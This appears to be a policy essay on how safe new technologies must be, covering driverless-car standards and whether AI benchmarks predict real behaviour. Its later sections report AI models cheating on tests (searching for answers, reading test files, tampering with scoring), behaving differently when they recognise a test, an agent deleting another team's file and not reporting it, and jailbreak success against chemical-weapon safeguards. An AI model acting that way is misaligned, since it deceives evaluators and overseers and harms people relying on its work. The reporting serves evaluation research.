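In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) surveyed 76 people in Oregon, members of a civic organisation and their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies. Contrary to Starr's assumption, the participants thought many of the existing risks were too high. They would tolerate more risk from an activity if it was useful, voluntary, familiar, well understood or under their own control. The sample was small and unrepresentative, so the study is better evidence of which features of a risk matter to people than of how much risk the public would accept.

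In Great Britain, 1,538 people died on the roads in 2025 out of a population of about 68 million, an average risk of about 1 in 44,000. A government that took existing risk as its threshold would accept automated cars that posed the same risk. But a passenger in a driverless taxi has less control than a driver, and a pedestrian has not chosen to share the street with driverless taxis. If Fischhoff and colleagues are right that control and choice matter, people will want automated cars to be safer than human drivers. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) found that respondents to a Chinese survey wanted them to be four to five times as safe.

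### Reasonable precautions and fixed numbers

British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces this law, added rough limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year was too high to impose on the public, and that a risk below 1 in a million was broadly acceptable. Between those limits, a firm should keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. The British road death rate falls in this range.

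Suppose an extra sensor costs £300 per car and would prevent one death for every 10,000 cars fitted with it. That is £3 million per death prevented. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the cost is one and a half times the benefit, which is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the maker should fit the sensor. A car could therefore be as safe as human drivers and still fail because its maker had left out a cheap precaution. The requirement also becomes stricter as sensors get cheaper. But firms have no fixed pass mark to look up in advance, and the regulator often has to rely on a firm's own figures for the cost of a precaution.

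A fixed number gives firms more certainty. Aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours came from a short calculation. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them:

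1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also started from existing risk. Under its 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Both numbers combine a record of past risk with a judgment about how much more to allow.

A government could set a numerical limit for driving in the same way. Suppose it wanted automated cars to cause a tenth as many deaths per mile as American drivers do, and divided that allowance equally among a hundred hazards. Each hazard could then cause one death in about 90 billion miles. No fleet could drive enough miles to demonstrate this. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by combining the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a neural network will fail to recognise a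 pedestrian.

### Cars that are only slightly safer than people

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes three standards that Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, considered for automated cars:

1. The cars should match a careful, competent person at the wheel.
2. They should match a driver who never has an accident that is their own fault.
3. They should be safer overall than the average driver.

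The average-driver standard applies to the record of a whole fleet. A regulator could also apply the other two standards to a single incident, as a court would apply Widen and Koopman's reasonable-driver test. Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. The Commissions recommended that the transport secretary choose and publish one.

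The difference between an average driver and a careful one can be large. Suppose that drunk or distracted people do 5 per cent of all driving and are ten times as dangerous per mile as everyone else. If a careful driver's risk is 1, the average is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

A car 10 per cent safer than the average driver would then have a risk of about 1.3, so a sober, attentive person who switched to it would face about 30 per cent more risk. The car would have to be 31 per cent safer than the average driver to match that person.

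In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND nevertheless argue for allowing automated cars that are only modestly safer than human drivers. They simulated hundreds of possible futures for American roads and compared releasing the cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades.

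Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and automated cars could take over a tenth of all driving. If these cars were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, they would prevent 400 deaths a year, or 4,000 over ten years. Waiting gains nothing if engineers would make the cars 90 per cent safer by the end of the decade with or without an early release. Early release might even speed up the improvement, since the cars would be driven in more unusual situations.

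The argument for waiting is strongest if early crashes could turn the public against the technology. Cars that were 90 per cent safer would prevent 3,600 deaths a year in this example. If anger over the early cars delayed the better ones by a little over 13 months, the delay would cancel out the 4,000 lives saved. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people are less tolerant of unfamiliar risks they cannot control, which suggests that such a reaction is possible. But nobody knows how likely it is or how long it would last, and a regulator could reduce the danger by starting with a small fleet.

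An overall improvement can also leave some people worse off. Suppose automated cars changed the number of deaths in a region as follows.

| | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 25 | −58% |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 20 | −33% |
| Cyclists | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Total | 100 | 60 | −40% |

The cars would pass any standard based on total deaths, but more cyclists would die while other people became safer. The increase would also be hard to confirm, because chance alone would produce 15 or more cyclist deaths in about one year out of twelve even if the underlying risk stayed the same. Waymo's published results show large reductions for both pedestrians and cyclists, so shifting risk onto cyclists is not inevitable.

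### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen the first of the Law Commissions' standards. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, and to have "particular regard" to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with them than without them.

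The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026. The Act allowed the department to demand more than careful and competent driving, but it proposed equivalence to that standard as the minimum. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard that officials could measure, that the United Nations was about to adopt the same benchmark, and that extra British requirements would delay cars that could save lives. It also pointed out that careful and competent driving is already a higher standard than average driving.

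The public is less sure about this standard. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent were in favour and 39 per cent against. Participants in six workshops commissioned by the department gave it moderate support but often found its wording ambiguous, and they liked it more when they understood that it meant better than average. Separate research by the consultancy DG Cities suggested that a higher standard could significantly increase public support for the cars.

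The phrase is familiar in British law. Courts decide whether someone drove carelessly or dangerously by asking how far their driving fell below what they would expect of a competent and careful driver. But courts ask this about one piece of driving that has already happened. An official who must approve a car needs to judge how it will drive in future, and the consultation produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving to help. The draft instead lists ten things that a self-driving vehicle should do:

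1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code.
2. Keep control at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly.
6. Improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.
7. Interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
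9. Drive itself only within the limits of its design.
10. Suit the territory where it will operate.

The sixth principle covers the cyclists in the example above, though the draft does not say how large an increase would be disproportionate. The tenth sets its own benchmark, under which anyone comparing a vehicle with human drivers should use data from similar places and from British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the rules.

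These principles describe behaviour, and the department infers safety outcomes from them. It says that if vehicles behave as careful and competent drivers do, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers, and the roads will become safer. Its driving-test agency has already adapted the framework for testing learner drivers into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for lane-keeping systems, where the benchmark would be a driver good enough to train as an examiner.

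Judging behaviour allows an examiner to notice a fault, such as a car passing a stopped school bus, long before it appears in injury statistics. But good behaviour in a test is only a proxy for safety, and it may be a worse proxy for machines than for people. An examiner who sees a learner stop for a pedestrian in a red coat can assume that the learner would also stop for one in a yellow coat. A car driven by a neural network might not stop for the second pedestrian, so it could pass the test and still have a dangerous fault that no human driver would share.

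The department considered two numerical alternatives. One would require a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, and the other would require a car to perform as well as the safest given percentage of drivers. It gave three reasons for rejecting both:

- **Too little data.** British trials will be too small and too local, in the short to medium term, to give statistically significant results.
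- **No sound benchmark.** Risk varies between types of road, official statistics may not cover every kind of collision, and problems at some police forces have made local figures unreliable.
- **Results known too late.** Nobody can count a vehicle's collisions until it is on the road, so the minister would not have the result when deciding whether to authorise it.

The first and third are good reasons not to require a collision rate before approval. They are weaker reasons for having no number at all, because the Act also requires the minister to report every year on the self-driving fleet's performance and whether the two outcomes are being met, and somebody will need to decide what counts as success. The lack of a benchmark is a problem for the yearly report too, and the draft's tenth principle makes that problem harder to solve, since crash statistics do not record how many miles careful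 people drive. The government could have proposed a provisional limit on injuries for fleets that had driven far enough, but it has left the choice of measures for later.

Some respondents to the Department for Transport's call for evidence in 2025 wanted a similar division. According to the department's summary of responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), they proposed that officials check the quality of a vehicle's design and testing before approval, then compare the vehicle with human drivers as data came in. Others thought a human benchmark was unambitious, because the public expects more of railways and airlines than of motorists.

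ITS UK, a transport technology association, called the draft principles "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. The minister, Justin Madders, confirmed there would be ongoing monitoring once vehicles were on the road, according to Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026). The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the principles require no competence from the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. At the end of November the principles were still a draft.

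### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a week after Britain opened its consultation, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The rules come in two texts. One is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The other is part of a separate agreement that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries in that agreement should begin the process of bringing the rules into national law, but a country that finds it cannot do so may give notice and explain why.

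Both texts rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A manufacturer might claim that its taxi will not hit a child who steps out from behind a parked van on a 20 mph street. It would support this with narrower claims, such as that the sensors detect a child within a certain time and the brakes then stop the car within a certain distance. It would supply evidence for each claim from simulations, test tracks and public roads, and would have to show that its simulations were realistic enough to trust. Overall, the manufacturer must show that the remaining risk is not "unreasonable".

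The rules also require audited safety management, a device that records safety data, and continued monitoring and reporting after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, found general requirements for how the system must drive, including that it "shall not cause a collision", but no objective, quantitative ones. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria.

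A safety case can draw on everything engineers know about a vehicle, which no single test could do. It can also differ between a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry. But somebody must still judge whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, and two authorities could read the same case and disagree. Some respondents to the British call for evidence also worried that regulators would rely too heavily on arguments that manufacturers had written.

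As a general concept, the UN text requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. In May 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain proposed guidance on how to apply this benchmark. Each manufacturer would explain how it had interpreted and used the benchmark. It could model a reference driver and compare reaction times, or list the behaviours expected of a good driver. The manufacturer would choose its own measure, subject to the authority's approval, much as Connecticut asks its AI verifiers to propose theirs.

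The UN group planned to submit its guidance for formal consideration in March 2027. The agenda for its meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026 still included how to assess a competent and careful driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Objective terms in American law

The United States voted for the UN rules, but its own law makes them hard to copy. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles without an authority's approval, so Congress required federal vehicle safety standards to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms.

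A federal appeals court explained the last requirement in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972). Carmakers had challenged a rule requiring cars to protect occupants in a crash without any action by the occupants, which in practice meant air bags. The rule limited the forces that a crash could exert on a dummy. The court accepted that the government could demand technology that carmakers had not yet perfected, but it found the description of the dummy too loose. Two dummies could fit the description but have necks of different flexibility, so the same car might pass with one and fail with the other. The court held that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions and must rely on instrument readings instead of anyone's opinion. The government later specified the dummy in much more detail.

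"A competent and careful human driver" is a far looser description than the one the court rejected. In a letter to NHTSA on 23 February, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, their suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, supported the UN rules as a first step but objected that the human benchmark "lacks objective measurement criteria". The rules do not define the driver or explain how a firm would show that its system was equivalent. The Alliance made similar complaints about other provisions, saying that a ban on causing collisions makes no allowance for the laws of physics or the unpredictability of other people, and that traffic laws often call for judgment and differ from one state to the next.

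The objection to the benchmark is sound under American law, and the Alliance's suggested alternative, that NHTSA develop measurable criteria for specific driving scenarios, is constructive. But the Alliance also asked the agency to rewrite the absolute requirements around "unreasonable risk", which no instrument can measure either. The letter serves carmakers' interests in both certainty and avoiding demanding rules.

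NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for ideas on how to define and assess the safety of automated driving objectively. On 10 March 2026 the agency announced that it was starting work on performance requirements, and its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says that it expects the work to produce one or more federal standards. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview republished as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. The agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests for them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In its national strategy in September, the US Department of Transportation again promised the first safety standards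 for the competency of automated vehicles, according to the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

Behavioural competency is one of the UN terms that the Alliance had criticised for lacking a clear method of measurement, so NHTSA will have to supply one. The agency might require a car travelling at 25 miles per hour to avoid a child-sized dummy that moves out from behind a van. It could specify the dummy, the van, the distance and the light, and a sensor could detect any contact. Tests like this would suit the faults that have embarrassed the industry, such as Waymo cars driving through construction zones at speed.

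Even with this test, the *Chrysler* requirement for identical results would be hard to meet, because a car run by machine learning may respond slightly differently each time. Suppose the car must avoid the dummy in all 20 runs. A car that succeeds 99 per cent of the time would have an 82 per cent chance of passing, and a car that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would still have a 12 per cent chance. Requiring more runs would fail more of the weaker cars, but also more of the good ones unless the rule allowed an occasional failure.

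Objectivity can also make cheating easier, because a manufacturer that knows the exact test can train its software on that scene. NHTSA could reduce this risk by publishing a range of conditions, such as every walking speed between two and five miles per hour, and choosing test points within it. The manufacturer would then know what its car had to do, but not which cases an inspector would try. The standard would still set clear thresholds only for the manoeuvres on the list, without specifying how much risk is acceptable from driving as a whole.

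### Numerical thresholds for advanced AI

Some researchers want limits on the probability that the most capable general-purpose models will cause a catastrophe. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the chance that they will lose control of a very powerful system. It is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, who later recalled that the scientists would go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million.

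In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which identifies something a model can do that calls for stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, and lets a government treat AI consistently with other dangerous technologies. But they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to use in deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

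Suppose a government will accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack that would otherwise have failed. Experts guess that ten groups a year might try, and that the model would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the limit. But if each guess could be ten times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. Such attacks are too rare for regulators to correct the estimate from experience, as they can with crashes.

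Governments have so far asked companies to set risk thresholds without specifying an acceptable probability of harm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless reduced. Each company could choose its own thresholds and define them by model capabilities, risk estimates or in other ways. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to define measurable tiers of risk. These tiers must refer to what a model can do and may also include estimates of the risk itself.

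The major developers' own policies have also relied mostly on capabilities. A typical threshold is whether a model could give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Such a threshold avoids guessing how many people would try, but it is a proxy for danger and gives little guidance on how much danger is acceptable. It also depends on reliable tests of what a model can do.

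## Whether tests of general-purpose models predict their behaviour

A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks, so nobody can list all the harms it might cause. The same model might draft a lease, repair a company's database and tell a diner whether a sauce contains peanuts. An automated driving system, by contrast, has one task, and most of the harm it can do comes from collisions.

Developers and governments test these models largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for example, consists of school mathematics word problems, and a model gets a point for each answer that exactly matches the correct one. A regulator could set a pass mark for such a test and rerun it whenever the developer changed the model. But the score is useful to the regulator only if it predicts how the model will behave in ordinary use.

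### Why a crash test predicts other crashes

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that no benchmark can do for AI what a crash test does for cars. If a car withstands a crash at 100 kilometres per hour, engineers expect it to withstand one at any lower speed. They know which factors determine the result, such as the car's speed and construction, and can use physics to work out how the result changes with each. They can therefore use one test to draw conclusions about many crashes they haven't staged.

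Language models have no equivalent theory. A model learns billions of correlations from text, and researchers do not know which features of a request determine the model's answer. It may do well on a benchmark by relying on an accidental pattern in the questions, then fail on requests that lack the pattern. A good score on one set of requests therefore does not guarantee good performance on another.

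Stanovsky and colleagues showed that small changes in the wording or formatting of requests can change a model's safety score. They took 160 test cases from AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse, produced 20 versions of each with the same meaning, and gave them all to 11 models. Another model graded the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score differed by at least 5 per cent between the best and worst versions, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20 per cent. Some models refused a request in one version and gave dangerous instructions in another.

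All 11 models were small by current standards, so the best models of late 2026 may be less sensitive to wording. The experiment is also a stronger argument against relying on a single wording than against benchmarks in general, since a regulator could average results over many wordings.

The lack of a theory is a more serious problem, though crash tests have not always predicted the results of other crashes either. Early air-bag tests let engineers predict what would happen to a man-sized dummy at a lower speed, but not to a child.

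### Sampling from real use

A statistician might reply that prediction doesn't require a causal theory. The trial of the eye-disease software would have been just as informative if nobody had known how the software worked, because its patients were the kind that clinics would see. Similarly, an inspector could judge a general-purpose model's answers to a random sample of the requests people make to it. The share of bad answers in the sample estimates the share in all similar use, whatever causes the errors. If the inspector found no failures in 3,000 random requests, the true failure rate would very probably be below one in a thousand.

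Stanovsky and colleagues partly accept this. For high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, they propose that a human expert stay involved and that auditors examine what the system produces in real use. For low-risk uses such as summarising documents, firms would only have to warn users, as the makers of hazardous household products must. Auditing real outputs measures outcomes, so they object to approving a system on its benchmark scores, not to measurement in general.

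The statistical reply is correct as long as future use resembles the sample. Suppose the restaurant's model from the earlier example gets 0.5 per cent of orders wrong and 10 per cent of allergy questions. If 1 per cent of messages are about allergies, its overall error rate is

0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

If the restaurant then advertises the model as an allergy adviser and such questions rise to a fifth of all messages, the error rate becomes

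0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.4%

The error rate has quadrupled although the model has not changed. An inspector who had recorded the two error rates separately could have predicted this, but would have had to know in advance that allergy questions were different.

Even a change of customers can make a model perform much worse. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office. The first attempt lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A second attempt, with improved models and better tools, went much better. But when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A random sample of its sales at Anthropic would not have predicted these failures.

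Sampling is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker looks for the requests on which the model fails. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports that 1.4 per cent of attempts to get help with chemical weapons get past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, somebody who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A random sample of ordinary requests might contain no such attempt. To regulate misuse, an inspector has to hire people to attack the model and measure how much effort they need to succeed.

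Rare harms, like road deaths, are hard to measure because doing so takes a very large sample. To show that fewer than one conversation in ten million led to a catastrophe, a regulator would need someone to examine about 30 million conversations and find no catastrophe. Many harms would not be visible in the conversation anyway, because they happen later and somewhere else. A modest audit can miss even fairly common harms. In the restaurant example, a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about ten allergy questions, and the chance that the model answered all of them correctly is more than one in three.

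The statistical reply therefore works best for a model that does repetitive work for a stable group of users who are not trying to make it fail. Handling the restaurant's orders fits this description, as do many individual uses of a general-purpose model, but the model's full range of uses does not.

### How researchers build benchmarks

A benchmark could still predict behaviour reasonably well if its tasks resembled the work people give to models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often researchers take the steps that would justify expecting this. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 papers at leading conferences.

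| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were of contested concepts. One of these is harmlessness, which safety benchmarks often aim to measure and which poses the same problem that Jacobs and Wallach identified for fairness.

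How researchers choose tasks can also limit what a score shows. Some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from an American competition that bans calculators. Its examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

Ignoring uncertainty is a particular problem for a regulator that sets a pass mark. If a model answers 80 per cent of 500 questions correctly, its true success rate on similar questions could easily be from 76.5 to 83.5 per cent. A rule with a pass mark of 80 per cent would have to specify which end of that range must reach it.

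When two experts assessed the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately. The review covered papers from 2018 to 2024, but not the private tests that companies and government institutes use. It examined how researchers design and justify benchmarks, not whether scores predict behaviour. A poorly justified benchmark might still predict behaviour well, but a regulator would have no reason to assume that it does.

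More recent checks are not much more encouraging. The research group Epoch AI reviews individual benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that it had verified one, found three flawed, and did not have enough information to judge four others.

### Benchmarks that wear out

A good benchmark can become less useful as models improve. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) represent a model's score, s, as

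s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic error and ε is random noise. B is how well the benchmark's questions distinguish between leading models, so a lower B makes the score noisier. Esposito and Zhang call B validity, but Jacobs and Wallach would call it reliability, because it affects only the random noise. They would look for validity problems in ξ.

B falls when questions become too easy. Suppose every leading model can answer the same 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. Scores of 97 and 98 per cent then mean that one model answered 70 of the remaining 100 questions and the other 80. Replacing the easy questions is expensive, because few experts can write questions that are difficult for the best models and still have defensible answers. Esposito and Zhang support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts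 to train and evaluate AI. The premium people earned over their usual pay was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This is evidence that good judgment is scarce, but it does not measure the validity of any benchmark.

Easy questions are a bigger problem for ranking models than for regulating them. A performance standard only has to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. If every model on the market could pass a sound test of allergy advice, the test would no longer show which was best, but the regulator would have achieved its aim.

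Leaked questions are a worse problem for a regulator, because repeated testing does not remove what they add to ξ. Many benchmarks are online, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current questions secret while publishing how the test works, including who writes the questions and how the organisers check for leaks. A developer that failed a secret test would want to see the evidence against it, so the regulator could release each set of questions after using it, provided it could afford to keep writing new ones.

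### Scores and real work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports how six models did on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. Staff graded the models' output by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, but Fable averaged 82 per cent on the tasks and Astra 65 per cent.

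Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in an earlier round, in October, the previous versions of the two companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The two companies' models were therefore close on the index in both rounds, but their average scores at work were the same in October and 17 points apart in the next round.

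Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty by comparison with earlier models rather than with people. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark. Combining many benchmarks into one score also hides how models differ on particular kinds of task. Lee shows that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index but trailed it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. A regulator who used the overall index to approve a programming tool could therefore prefer the model that is weaker at programming.

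The 17-point gap is imprecise. The October round had only 11 tasks, so two tasks on which one model got full marks and the other got none would create a gap of about that size. All the tasks also came from one small research organisation. But the study is good evidence that models tied on a broad index may not perform equally well in a particular job. A regulator concerned with one job should test models on that job, even though grading the work by hand costs much more.

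### Tuning to the test

Developers have strong incentives to do well on benchmarks, since a high score attracts customers and investors. In April 2025, for example, Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had taken second place on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. But Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the second-place version was experimental, but LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer.

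Like the Volkswagen affair, this was a failure of monitoring, because the product tested was not the one customers received. A regulator could prevent the simplest form of this failure by testing the released version, but would find it harder to stop a developer from training that version to please the people who vote.

Esposito and Zhang point out that developers can also influence which abilities a benchmark covers, and that they gain more from doing so as more depends on the score. If a law required models to pass a benchmark before being sold, companies would have more reason to lobby over its contents and to train for it. A benchmark that predicts behaviour well may therefore predict it less well once it becomes a legal requirement.

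Models can also cheat on a test without their developers planning it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks that required them to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. On average the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but they solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. They cheated by, for example, searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Cheating made some models' pass rates up to five times too high.

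How much cheating people find depends on how hard they look. Kouremetis mentions that NIST, the US standards institute, found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of the records it examined from a related benchmark. NIST warns that its figures describe what its software detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". UK AISI likewise treats its results as lower bounds, because the model it uses to look for cheating may miss some. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect whether a model used one.

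Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, according to research that Gardhouse and colleagues cite.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has nevertheless put measured performance into law. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. These duties will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

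Article 15 is a loosely specified performance standard. It names outcomes but sets no thresholds, and the provider chooses the accuracy metric it declares. Stanovsky and colleagues complain that words like "robust" and "reliable" appear throughout AI regulation without definitions or test procedures. The Act doesn't define consistency either.

This may not matter much for an image classifier. Suppose a hospital uses one to detect tumours. Specialists can label 10,000 scans, and the provider can report how many tumours the system found and how many healthy patients it flagged. To test robustness, the provider can darken the images or use a different scanner and see how far the results fall. To test consistency, it can repeat the test every few months. A regulator would still have to decide what level was "appropriate", but everyone would know what the figures meant.

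Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an AI agent that allocates scarce housing aid. The agent may have to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so there may be no single correct decision. Suppose one flat is available, and the candidates are a family with two children in a damp room and a wheelchair user who cannot leave a third-floor flat without help. Two careful officials could choose differently. If the provider used officials' past decisions as the correct answers, "95 per cent accurate" would mean only that the agent usually agreed with the officials, including when they were wrong. Measuring consistency doesn't help, because an agent can make the same questionable choice every time.

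Some of the agent's work has right answers. An inspector could count how often it misread an applicant's income, offered a home to someone ineligible or exceeded its budget. The inspector could submit the same applications in a different order and check whether the results changed. A council could adopt a points system that ranked the family and the wheelchair user, and accuracy would then mean following the points correctly. But the council would have made the difficult choice itself, and the accuracy figure would not show whether it had chosen well.

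Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness suits agents better than accuracy does, because it concerns how behaviour holds up as conditions change. But they object that the Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, and suggests remedies such as backup systems and fail-safe plans. An agent can cause harm without any technical fault. They cite pricing software at German petrol stations, which researchers found had colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. The software was working, so a backup system would not have helped.

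It may also be unclear whether Article 15 applies to an agent, because a system's high-risk status depends partly on its intended use. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A provider might therefore have to declare an accuracy level for a system with no fixed task.

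### Cheating rates as a performance standard

For agents, it may be easier to measure whether they break rules than whether they make the best decision. Gray Swan published such a measure on 1 December 2026. The test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

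The differences between the 20 models are large.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

This measure has several advantages for a regulator. It applies to any agent that can attempt the tasks, whatever its design. Most people would agree that deleting another team's file was wrong, so the outcome is less contested than fairness. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

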